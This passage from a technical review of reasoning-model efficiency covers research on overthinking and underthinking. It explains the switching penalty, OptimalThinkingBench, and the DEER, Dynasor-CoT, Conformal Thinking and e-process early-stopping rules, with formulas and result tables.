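Wang and colleagues also intervened in the reasoning, which gives better evidence about cause. Their method makes words such as "alternatively" less likely near the start of a thought. Before a model's next-token probabilities exist, each vocabulary entry has a raw score called a logit. The software raises e to the power of each logit and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The penalty changes some of the logits before this conversion:

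new logit = old logit − α, for switching words in the first β tokens of a thought

All other logits stay the same. The researchers chose α = 3 and β = 600. At a temperature of 1, the penalty divides the odds of a switching word by e³, or about 20. A switching word with a probability of 0.5 drops to about 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.9 drops to about 0.31, so the model can still switch when it strongly favors doing so. The penalty ends after 600 tokens. If the model then switches, a new thought begins and the penalty applies again.

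The method needs no retraining and does not use confidence. It applies the same penalty whether the current approach is promising or hopeless. The researchers picked the two settings from a grid of values tested on AIME 2022 and 2023, where accuracy ranged from 35.2 to 39.8 per cent without a smooth pattern. They then sampled 32 responses per problem on other test sets:

| Test set and model | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words without | Switching words with |
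|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 5: QwQ-32B-Preview | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| GPQA Diamond: QwQ-32B-Preview | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024: QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| AIME 2024: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| AIME 2024: DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every case, although the gains of 0.6 and 1.0 points are small enough to be sampling noise. Accuracy fell to 72.4 per cent when a prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea.

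It is less clear that the penalty works by reducing underthinking. The largest gain in accuracy, 5.8 points, came with the smallest reduction in switching words, 14 per cent. On GPQA the penalty removed 65 per cent of them and accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues report that QwQ-32B-Preview's underthinking score on AIME 2024 fell from 40.6 to 35.8 per cent. This version of the score counts every correct response as 0, so it falls automatically when accuracy rises. Dividing by the share of wrong responses gives the average for wrong responses alone, which fell only from about 66 to 64 per cent.

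### Too little thinking: OptimalThinkingBench

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses "underthinking" in its second sense, to mean answering hard questions with too little reasoning. The benchmark, first released in August 2025, has an easy half that tests for overthinking and a hard half that tests for underthinking.

The easy half has 133 easy mathematics problems and 1,327 general questions from 72 fields, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. Llama-4-Maverick wrote the general questions and answered each one eight times. The researchers kept a question only if all eight answers matched the reference. The hard half has 550 generated puzzles of 11 types, including mazes and Go problems, and 60 competition mathematics problems. The researchers chose these tasks because a small Qwen3 model that writes a chain of thought did clearly better on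 them than a much larger one that does not.

On the easy half, a correct answer earns less credit the more thinking tokens the model uses. Without thinking it earns 1 point, after 250 tokens 0.75, and after 1,000 tokens or more nothing. The average is the easy score, E. On the hard half, the score is plain accuracy, H, with no deduction for length. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

combined score = 2EH / (E + H)

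The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model has to do well on both halves. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without a thinking mode, E is 97.1 and H is 21.7. The ordinary average would be 59.4, but the combined score is 35.4. Results for some of the 33 models are:

| Model | Thinking tokens per easy question | Easy score | Hard accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
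| o3 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, not thinking | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

No model did well on both halves. Thinking nearly tripled Qwen3-235B's accuracy on hard questions but lowered its combined score, because the model typically wrote more than 1,000 tokens on questions it could answer without thinking. The ranking depends heavily on the 1,000-token limit, which the researchers chose. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the same answers would earn most of the credit.

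Non-thinking models do poorly on the hard half partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. Accuracy alone also cannot show why a thinking model failed. Mistral's Magistral-Small averaged 16,788 tokens on these questions and got 42.9 per cent right. Its wrong answers all count as underthinking, whether it stopped too soon, switched approaches too often or lacked the ability.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did not think less on easy questions:

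| Parameters | Thinking tokens per easy question | Accuracy gained by thinking, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 1,519 | 3.7 points |
| 8 billion | 1,588 | 0.9 points |
| 14 billion | 1,373 | 0.4 points |
| 32 billion | 1,415 | −0.1 points |
| 235 billion | 1,632 | 0.2 points |

Aggarwal and colleagues write that on the general questions, thinking generally gets longer as models get larger, from about 750 to 950 tokens, though without a clear trend. When the mathematics problems are included, its length does not rise steadily with model size. The benefit of thinking almost disappears at 8 billion parameters and above. The larger models therefore overthink more in the sense that they use about as many tokens as the smaller ones for a smaller gain.

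### Length, difficulty and correctness

If underthinking means that a chain is too short, longer chains should do better on some problems. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, looked for such problems using two models with 1.5 billion parameters, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. They sampled ten responses to each of about 15,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. On MATH, correct responses averaged fewer than 3,000 tokens and wrong ones more than 6,000.

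This difference would appear even if length had no effect on accuracy. Suppose a model always writes 1,000 tokens on an easy question and is right nine times out of ten, and always writes 5,000 tokens on a hard question and is right twice out of ten. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the correct responses average about 1,730 tokens and the wrong ones about 4,560, even though all responses to the same question have the same length. The correlation arises because hard questions require more work and produce more errors.

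Su and colleagues therefore ranked the ten responses to each question by length. The distilled model was most accurate with its second-shortest response on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR was most accurate with its shortest on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. Accuracy declined for responses longer than these. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect on the harder problems of AIME 2024, where taking the shortest of eight responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B raised accuracy from 61.3 to 74.4 per cent. Their switching penalty improved the same model's accuracy much less.

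Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but it does not prove that extra length causes errors, because an early mistake can lead to contradictions that the model then uses thousands of tokens trying to resolve. Su and colleagues also cut off every response at 8,000 tokens. A response that reaches the limit usually has no answer and counts as wrong, so some of the longest responses fail because of the limit.

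Their evidence that models underthink hard questions is weaker. They compared questions that neither model solved in ten attempts with questions that only one of them sometimes solved. A model that adjusts its response length to difficulty should write more on the questions that neither could solve. On MATH, DeepScaleR wrote less on them (5,846 tokens, against 6,646 on the questions it sometimes solved), while the distilled model wrote more (6,500 against 5,412). On GSM8K, neither model showed a statistically significant difference. Of the four comparisons, only DeepScaleR's on MATH clearly fits underthinking, and even that one doesn't show that longer responses would have succeeded.

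Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported a similar drop in effort in much larger models. They gradually increased the difficulty of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. Thinking tokens rose at first, then fell near the point where accuracy dropped to almost zero, although most models were well below their token limits. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some responses deliberately cut long lists of moves short, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In a few trials, models usually succeeded with 15 disks when they had to write a program instead of listing the moves. Shojaee and colleagues then removed the unsolvable puzzles and the largest Hanoi ones, and replied that failures begin at seven or eight disks. Lawsen had estimated that output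 limits would not matter before 12 or 13. The drop in effort therefore seems real, but it may partly reflect a habit of abbreviating. Newer models do not show it on problems they can solve. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's reasoning tokens grow in proportion to problem size, and *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro's grow in proportion to the complexity of the plan. However, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy still dropped sharply beyond a certain difficulty.

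### One behaviour, two diagnoses

Wang and colleagues call frequent switching underthinking, but many others call it overthinking. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) discusses their finding under overthinking and reserves "underthinking" for reasoning that is abnormally short or missing. Another survey, *Don't Overthink It* (2025), lists repeated self-doubt caused by low confidence as a form of overthinking. The paper on ReBalance, a method that steers a model's hidden states according to the model's confidence, also describes frequent switching as overthinking.

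The ellipse example fits both descriptions, because the model did too little work on its first approach and wrote 7,270 tokens after leaving it. But the two diagnoses suggest different remedies. For Wang and colleagues, the model should have stayed with the first approach and finished the algebra. If the fault is overthinking, the natural remedy is to suppress the hesitation or end the chain early, which works only if the model already has a good answer. Stopping at token 411 would not have helped, because the model had no answer yet.

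In practice the remedies overlap, since both may make switching less likely. Wang and colleagues' penalty, a remedy for underthinking, may even save tokens by shortening chains. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's switching words were about 580 tokens apart without the penalty and 942 apart with it. Multiplying these gaps by the number of switching words gives a crude estimate of chain length, roughly 8,000 tokens without the penalty and 5,400 with it.

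If underthinking means too short a chain, the obvious remedy is to make the model write more. Wang and colleagues mention a method that adds the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to finish. That could help a model that stops before checking its work, but in a chain like the ellipse example, the model would probably start yet another approach.

Methods that shorten reasoning risk making models think too little. Aggarwal and colleagues tried six combinations of model and method, and accuracy on the hard half fell in five of them, by as much as 13.1 points. The exception was AdaptThink, which uses reinforcement learning to reward brevity as well as correctness. It cut a distilled 7-billion-parameter model's thinking on easy questions by 82 per cent and raised its accuracy on hard ones from 23.6 to 25.4 per cent.

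A controller that reacts to switching or unstable confidence also has to allow for useful switches, since a model whose first approach is wrong must abandon it to succeed. Neither the number of switches nor the length of the reasoning chain shows whether the abandoned approach would have worked.

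## DEER, which stops when a trial answer is confident

When a model writes "Wait" and starts to question its work, the text alone does not show whether the doubt is worth pursuing. DEER (Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning) has the model give a trial answer at these points and ends the reasoning chain if the answer's tokens have high enough probabilities. It requires access to token probabilities and the ability to edit the chain, but no training.

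Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, first checked whether a model could stop reasoning early and still answer correctly. They took complete chains of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, cut them after 20 to 90 per cent of their length and made the model answer from what remained. On AIME 2024, at least one cut led to the correct answer for about three quarters of the problems. On MATH-500, the model needed only the first fifth of its reasoning to solve 60.8 per cent of the problems that it solved with the full chain. The figure for GPQA was 35.1 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

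Finding the best place to cut the reasoning this way requires knowing the solutions, just as finding OTBench's peaks does. Yang and colleagues propose using the model's confidence in a trial answer instead.

### From "Wait" to a decision

The software watches the chain for a word that marks a transition, which in the main experiments is "Wait". When the model writes it, the software replaces it with a prompt for the final answer, and the model completes a trial answer. For each token of that answer, the software records the highest probability in the next-token distribution, then takes the average:

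C = (1/n) Σ max p(aᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the trial answer, and max p(aᵢ) is the highest probability the model assigns to any token at position i. If C exceeds a threshold λ, the software inserts the end marker and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise, the software deletes the trial answer, restores the "Wait" and lets the model continue reasoning.

The code repository, *DEER* (2025), sets the confidence threshold λ to 0.95. In tests with the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, values from 0.94 to 0.97 gave similar results, while 0.9 saved little more text and lowered accuracy considerably.

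In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the chain continues after two trial answers and stops after the third. The problem gives three corners of a parallelogram, (5, 3), (6, 8) and (7, 4), and asks for x + y at the fourth corner, where x must be greater than 7. The model works out the corner (6, −1), which breaks that condition. At the next "Wait", its trial answer is 6 + (−1), with a confidence of 0.73, so the chain continues and the model identifies the mistake. A second attempt leads to the same corner, and the trial answer is 10, with a confidence of 0.53. The third attempt pairs the corners differently and finds (8, 9). The trial answer, 17, is correct and has a confidence of 0.9993, so the chain stops.

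DEER measures confidence in a trial answer, which can differ greatly from confidence in the running text. Just before the first trial answer, the model was solving equations such as 7 − x = 1. Tokens in routine algebra usually have probabilities close to 1, yet the answer scored only 0.73. The model can also be confident in its answer but unsure how to word the next sentence. ReBalance, the method in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), steers reasoning using stepwise confidence, which is measured on text that the model writes and keeps. DEER uses a few tokens that the model would not have written at that point without the interruption, so evidence that one measure works is not evidence that the other does.

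The choice of average matters when trial answers are long. Suppose nineteen of a trial answer's twenty tokens have a probability of 0.999, and the remaining one, the digit that decides whether the answer is right, has a probability of 0.3. The arithmetic mean, 0.964, is high enough to stop the chain, but the geometric mean, 0.941, is not. Yang and colleagues saw predictable tokens mask uncertain ones in this way in programming tasks, where a trial answer is a whole program. For the Qwen3 models, which they found overconfident, their code uses the geometric mean and also requires the model to produce the end marker itself after the trial answer.

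### What the trials cost

"Wait" divides the 14-billion-parameter model's full chains into about 15 stretches of reasoning per problem on MATH-500 and 56 on AIME 2024, and DEER can run a trial at each boundary. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, replayed a version of DEER on stored chains and counted an average of 8.6 trials per problem. At one setting, counting the discarded trial answers reduced the token saving from 30.3 to 28.2 per cent.

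Before each trial, the model needs the whole chain so far. Software that reprocesses the chain each time would read 4.19 times as many tokens as the full chains contain, at the same setting. Serving software can avoid most of this by keeping the intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory. Mo and colleagues cite an example from *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026), in which a stopping policy used 32 per cent fewer tokens with such a memory but 121 per cent more without it.

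In tests by Yang and colleagues, DEER cut running time by 43 to 47 per cent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems easier than AIME's. They also designed a way to compute the trial answer while the chain continues, which hides most of the remaining delay.

### The authors' results

The first version of the paper tested four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent with the full chain and then with DEER:

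| Parameters | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68.4 → 73.2 | 42.5 → 47.5 | 5.6 → 6.6 | 20.0 → 20.0 | 31% |
| 7 billion | 86.0 → 87.4 | 70.0 → 82.5 | 24.8 → 27.3 | 26.7 → 33.3 | 30% |
| 14 billion | 86.0 → 87.0 | 82.5 → 77.5 | 52.0 → 52.5 | 50.0 → 60.0 | 43% |
| 32 billion | 89.2 → 88.6 | 87.5 → 87.5 | 48.5 → 59.1 | 56.7 → 63.3 | 37% |

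Average accuracy rose for every model, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Several of the largest changes involve few problems. A change of 12.5 points on AMC amounts to five problems, and 10 points on AIME amounts to three. The 10.6-point gain on GPQA is more substantial because it represents 21 questions. QwQ-32B's chains became 24 per cent shorter, but it made three more errors, partly because it often went on reasoning after the end marker. The conference version, *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2026), extends the tests to 11 models and 10 benchmarks. It reports average accuracy gains of 0.3 to 5.0 per cent, with chains 19.1 to 80.1 per cent shorter.

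The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 5.6 per cent on GPQA, far below what guessing would give, so most of its responses must have contained no usable answer. Yang and colleagues always took the most probable token and stopped every response at 16,384 tokens. Small models easily fall into loops when the most probable token is always chosen. In one example, about seating a committee around a table, the full chain repeats "Wait, so which approach is correct?" until it reaches the limit, while DEER answers correctly after 870 tokens. Some of DEER's gains therefore come from stopping chains that would not have ended on their own, and a simpler rule that forces an answer near the limit might achieve part of those gains.

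### A less favourable rerun

Li and colleagues ran DEER as a competitor to ReBalance. On MATH-500, accuracy fell for all four of their models:

| Model | Full chain | DEER | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.6% | 67.0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.8% | 87.8% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.8% | 93.0% | 37% |
| QwQ-32B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 30% |

The two largest models solved four and two fewer problems, which could be chance. The smallest model solved 63 fewer, and it also did worse on four of the five other mathematics benchmarks in the rerun.

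For that model, Yang and colleagues had reported that DEER raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.8 points, from 68.4 to 73.2 per cent, with a nearly identical cut in length, 49 per cent. In the rerun, accuracy fell from 79.6 per cent with full chains to 67.0 with DEER. The two results differ by 17.4 points, of which 11.2 come from the full chains' higher score in the rerun and 6.2 from DEER's lower one. If the original full chains often ended in loops, stopping early could have prevented many failures. In a rerun with fewer loops, it would mostly have cut short chains that were going to be correct.

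Differing settings could explain some of that remainder, since they can make DEER stop at quite different points from one paper to another. The repository's recommended settings are a limit of 16,000 tokens and a "think ratio" of 0.6, which is apparently the share of the limit available for thinking. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ran DEER with a threshold of 0.9, a ratio of 0.5 and a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

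Settings do not readily explain why the smallest model lost so much more than the others within one rerun. A weaker model is wrong more often when it first arrives at an answer, so it depends more on the checking that DEER removes. Its confidence may also be a poorer guide. According to a summary of the conference version on Paper Notes, small models are sensitive to the wording of the prompt for the trial answer. To address this, DEER-Pro takes the mean confidence across several prompts and subtracts the average deviation. If four prompts give 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.83, the mean is 0.95 and the average deviation is 0.06, so the adjusted confidence is 0.89 and the model continues reasoning. Li and colleagues' results cannot separate the effect of a poor confidence signal from that of a greater need for checking.

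Mo and colleagues' replay avoids differences in sampling because the chains were generated before any stopping rule was applied. Plain DEER raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 0.8 points and lowered the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's by 4.8, while saving 16 and 20 per cent of tokens respectively. These averages are rough because they give equal weight to MATH-500, AMC and AIME, although AMC and AIME contributed only 8 and 6 problems. They still suggest that the accuracy losses are not limited to Li and colleagues' setup.

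### Dynasor-CoT: stopping when answers agree

Dynasor-CoT also asks for trial answers but ignores their probabilities. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, take one at fixed intervals, such as every 64 tokens, and then let the chain resume. The rule depends on how many of the last w trial answers match the latest one:

agreement = (matching answers among the last w) / w

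If the last five answers are 12, 15, 15, 15 and 15, agreement is 0.8. The chain stops when agreement reaches a set threshold. Trial answers that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm" do not count. Fu and colleagues saved 11 to 29 per cent of tokens on AIME, AMC and MATH-500 at the same accuracy, using distilled models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The justification for the rule is a proof that a long enough run of equal answers indicates the final one. The proof assumes that the model's output distribution settles and then stays the same. A chain that holds a provisional answer and later revises it breaks this assumption. On one MATH-500 problem, Mo and colleagues found that the distilled 7-billion-parameter model answered 37 in ten consecutive trials before its chain reached the correct answer, 46. A rule that requires three equal answers stops that chain at token 256.

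The released code also requires three equal answers by default. In Mo and colleagues' replay, this setting saved 77 per cent of tokens on the 7-billion-parameter model but lowered accuracy by 56 points. On Qwen3-8B, it saved 90 per cent and lowered accuracy by 70 points. In Li and colleagues' rerun on MATH-500, Dynasor-CoT saved only 8 to 26 per cent of tokens and lost at most 2.4 points. The much smaller savings suggest that this rerun used a setting that waits far longer before stopping. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dynasor-CoT was more accurate than DEER (77.2 per cent against 67.0) but saved fewer tokens (18 per cent against 50).

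### Confident wrong answers

Both rules can end a chain on a wrong answer that further reasoning would have corrected. For DEER, the first version of the paper allows a count. Yang and colleagues report, for some models, how many problems the full chain or DEER solved between them. Subtracting each method's own score gives the answers lost and gained by stopping:

| Model and benchmark | Solved with full chain | Solved with DEER | Lost by stopping | Gained by stopping |
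|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MATH-500 | 430 | 437 | 24 | 31 |
| 7B, AMC 2023 | 28 | 33 | 4 | 9 |
| 14B, GPQA Diamond | 103 | 104 | 25 | 26 |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 15 | 18 | 2 | 5 |

The model always took the most probable token, so both methods followed the same chain until DEER stopped, and the stop should account for nearly all of these changes. On GPQA, DEER had a net gain of one question but lost 25 correct answers, almost a quarter of those the full chain got right. Some of those 25 may have been lucky guesses among four options. On MATH-500, where guessing rarely works, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 5.6 per cent of its correct answers.

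Confident errors are more common than these losses. On AIME 2024, DEER stopped 27 of the 14-billion-parameter model's 30 chains early, but the model solved only 18 problems, so at least nine of the 27 trial answers that passed the threshold led to wrong final answers. The full chain would have solved only two of the problems that the model missed with DEER. Stopping the other chains saved tokens without lowering accuracy, which is why DEER can do well on average with a confidence score that is often wrong. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) describe a related asymmetry in which correct chains often reach a confident answer early, while wrong ones run long and their confidence is less reliable.

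When DEER interrupts the model less often, it has fewer chances to accept a wrong answer. When Yang and colleagues used "Alternatively" as the signal instead of "Wait", the number of stretches per MATH-500 chain fell from about 15 to 5. The 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over the four benchmarks rose from 69.3 to 72.6 per cent, but the reduction in length fell from 43 to 31 per cent. The stretches were also longer, so the model had usually finished more of an approach before each trial.

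For Qwen3 models, the added end-marker condition may matter more than the confidence threshold. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500. Stopping whenever the model produced the end marker after a trial answer gave higher accuracy than stopping based only on the model's confidence in that answer.

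## Confidence compared with answer stability and hidden-state probes

The results for DEER and Dynasor-CoT do not show whether confidence or agreement is the better signal, because the two methods also differ in when they prompt for a trial answer and how strict they are. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, October 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, which fed three signals to the same stopping rules and measured accuracy at equal token counts.

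### Three signals from one chain

Each signal is a number between 0 and 1, computed at the end of every step, and a higher value favours stopping.

Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the step. It is nearly the same as stepwise confidence, but it uses the probability of each token the model wrote instead of the highest probability at that position. Lee and colleagues credit this signal to the DEER paper, but they compute it from the running text, so their results for confidence do not apply to DEER.

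The entropy signal does use a trial answer, but only the distribution for its first token, an idea from *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025). Lee and colleagues convert the entropy H, in natural logarithms, to the common scale:

signal = 1 − min(1, H / ln 10)

The signal is 0 if ten first tokens are equally likely and 0.70 if only two are. But a single token can be misleading. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a model can divide its probability between 120 and 175 and still put all of it on 1 as the first token.

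Stability is the number of consecutive steps with the same trial answer, capped at eight and divided by eight, so three equal answers give 0.375. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, measured how far into a reasoning chain the answer stops changing. This most often happened about 80 per cent of the way through for GSM8K and MATH-500 and about 90 per cent for GPQA and AIME 2024. That measurement needs the whole chain, so while the model is still writing, the software can only count how many steps the current answer has lasted.

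### Conformal Thinking and its fifty chains

Each of these signals needs a cut-off, and one that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose a tolerable error rate, then calculates the cut-offs from validation chains (those for problems with known answers).

Their rule has two thresholds. When the signal rises above the upper one, the chain ends and the model answers. The lower threshold rises as the chain gets longer, and a chain whose signal falls below it ends without an answer. This threshold is meant for problems the model cannot solve, where confidence may never reach the upper threshold and the chain would otherwise run to its token limit. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the lower threshold saved many tokens when at least half of the problems were unsolvable, but few when only a quarter were.

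To set the upper threshold, the software replays the validation chains with each candidate value and counts how often a chain stops on a wrong answer. Because a small sample can look good by luck, it adds a margin:

adjusted risk = observed risk + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of validation chains and δ is the accepted probability that the calibration fails. The software keeps the candidate thresholds whose adjusted risk is within the user's target and picks the one that wastes the fewest steps. With 50 chains and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.17, so even a threshold that made no errors on the validation chains would miss a target of 10 per cent. Meeting that target would take 150 error-free chains.

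In return, the user gets a guarantee that the true risk is within the target with probability at least 1 − δ. When Wang, Suresh and colleagues repeated the calibration on 40 random splits of 1,011 AIME problems, the risk on the remaining problems stayed below the target, but it often exceeded the target without the margin.

The proof assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the validation problems. A different model, benchmark or token limit can change how often a given confidence value accompanies a wrong answer, and the 50 chains can't reveal that change. Wang, Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds, although the thresholds may still work. In their tests, thresholds calibrated on either AIME or GPQA kept the risk below the target on the other, perhaps because the margin is so wide. Moving from short to long chains hardly affected the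 upper threshold but caused problems for the lower one, whose shape depends on length.

Lee and colleagues calibrated the rule on Qwen3-8B's AIME chains and found that applying it to other models and benchmarks also used more tokens than necessary. Strict targets were often impossible to meet with 50 chains, and with looser targets the thresholds were too conservative and stopped chains too late.

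### A running product of bets

Lee and colleagues' own rule uses no validation chains. It looks at how the signal moves within a single chain and measures the evidence for stopping with an e-process, a statistical tool that works like the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes part of it before every step:

E = (1 + λ₁φ₁) × (1 + λ₂φ₂) × … × (1 + λₜφₜ)

The outcome φ of each step lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when the signal moves in favour of stopping. The stake λ lies between 0 and 0.5, and the software must set it before the outcome is known. The stake starts at zero and grows after favourable outcomes. With a stake of 0.5 and an outcome of 0.3, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.15.

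The null hypothesis is that, given everything so far, the expected outcome of the next step is zero or less. If it holds, no way of choosing the stakes yields an expected profit. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, then limits how often luck alone can make the gambler rich:

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 units, and the probability of getting there is p. The expected wealth on quitting is then at least 20p. It cannot be more than the 1 unit the gambler started with, so p is at most 1/20. This limit applies to the whole chain, so the software can check the product after every step without raising the false alarm rate, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test at every step would raise it.

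For α = 0.05, the product has to reach 20. If every step multiplies it by 1.15, it is 18.8 after 21 steps and 21.6 after 22, so the chain stops at step 22.

Two such products run at once on the same signal. For the commit stream, the outcome is the signal minus its slow moving average, which moves 5 per cent of the way towards the signal at each step. This product grows while the signal is above its recent level. If it reaches its limit first, the chain ends and the current trial answer becomes the final one. For the abstain stream, the outcome is +1 when the signal falls, −1 when it rises and 0 when it stays the same. If this product reaches its limit first, the chain ends without an answer and the problem goes to the user's chosen fallback. If neither product reaches its limit, the model finishes its chain as usual.

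### Results on twelve pairs of model and dataset

Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, MATH-500 and two other collections of hard mathematics problems, OlympiadBench and DeepScaleR. With full chains, the models averaged 72.6 per cent. The table gives the highest average accuracy that each combination of signal and rule reached with no more than half of the tokens:

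| Signal | Conformal Thinking, both exits | E-process, both exits | Conformal Thinking, commit only | E-process, commit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the text | 35.7% | 36.4% | 40.8% | not reached |
| Entropy of the first answer token | 44.1% | 44.4% | 54.5% | not reached |
| Stability of trial answers | 41.5% | 57.4% | 53.8% | 56.7% |

"Not reached" means that no setting of α brought the tokens down to half.

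With both exits, the e-process reached 57.4 per cent accuracy with stability and 36.4 per cent with confidence. This 21-point gap depends heavily on the rule. Under Conformal Thinking, the same two signals were about 6 points apart, and with the commit exit alone, entropy did slightly better than stability. The e-process's lead over Conformal Thinking also depends on whether Conformal Thinking is allowed to abstain. Abstaining lowered its accuracy by 5 to 12 points, and without it, its best result at this budget was 54.5 per cent, only 3 points below the e-process.

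The losses from abstaining suggest that chains ending without an answer count as wrong. In a further test on GPQA, the e-process using confidence scored well below chance (11.2 per cent) with a fifth of the tokens, which fits this reading.

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result for confidence to the way the confidence of a chain's text and the entropy signal level off near their maximum once the chain is on track. Conformal Thinking can still compare a flat signal with a fixed threshold. But the commit stream compares the signal with its own moving average, which soon catches up, so its bets win almost nothing.

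The outcomes in the commit stream always add up to 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05) times the total rise of the moving average. Since no stake exceeds ½, a signal that stays at or above its average has to raise that average by about 0.32 before the product can reach 20. If the confidence of the text starts at 0.85, it can rise by only 0.15, so the product can never get much above 4. Stability always starts at one eighth, so it has plenty of room to rise. The comparison therefore shows that confidence suits this rule badly, but not whether the level of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

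Stability also takes more computation, because it needs a trial answer after every step, whereas the confidence of the text needs no extra computation. Over a full chain, the trial answers would add 45 to 85 per cent to the number of tokens. Lee and colleagues write that their token counts include the trial answers, but their main results are hard to reconcile with one of their appendices. In the appendix, accuracy at half the computation of a full chain is 47.8 per cent for the e-process with stability, 43.4 for Conformal Thinking with confidence and 43.5 for cutting all chains at a fixed fraction of the budget. They also write there that counting the trial answers would change accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, which does not explain the 57.4 per cent in the main results. By the appendix's figures, stability is about 4 points better than the fixed cut, which uses no signal.

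### False alarms and wrong answers

The guarantee from Ville's inequality covers only false alarms, in which the product reaches its limit although the signal has no tendency to rise. If a model keeps giving the same wrong trial answer, stability rises and the chain stops on that answer without breaching the guarantee. For α = 0.05 and light smoothing of the signal, the formulas imply that a chain whose trial answer never changes commits at the eighteenth step, whether the answer is right or wrong.

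Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and measured its effect. At α = 0.1, 26 per cent of all chains committed to a wrong answer when the full chain would have ended with the right one. At α = 0.01, 13 per cent did. An α of 0.1 therefore does not mean an error rate of 10 per cent. Losses were greatest on hard problems. At α = 0.1, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost 19 per cent of its correct answers on MATH-500 and 61 per cent on AIME.

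Even the guarantee about the signal is weaker in practice. The moving average lags behind any rising signal, so an ordinary chain that settles on an answer already violates the null hypothesis. For such cases, Lee and colleagues prove a looser limit, α multiplied by a constant that bounds the expected final value of the product. They measured constants between 158 and 1,118 for the commit stream. With α = 0.01 and the smallest of these, the limit on the probability is 1.58, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The direction of the effect does carry over to new models, since a smaller α consistently produced fewer wrong commitments, but the actual error rate still has to be measured on problems with known answers.

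They suggest adding a calibration step for users who need a limit on wrong answers. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (November 2026) describes one such method, Tail-CRC. It uses the token probabilities of the final answer from a single chain to decide whether to submit that answer, and controls the average risk of submitting a wrong one. It needs calibration data, and it judges completed answers, so it does not decide when to stop reasoning.

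### Why other tests favour confidence

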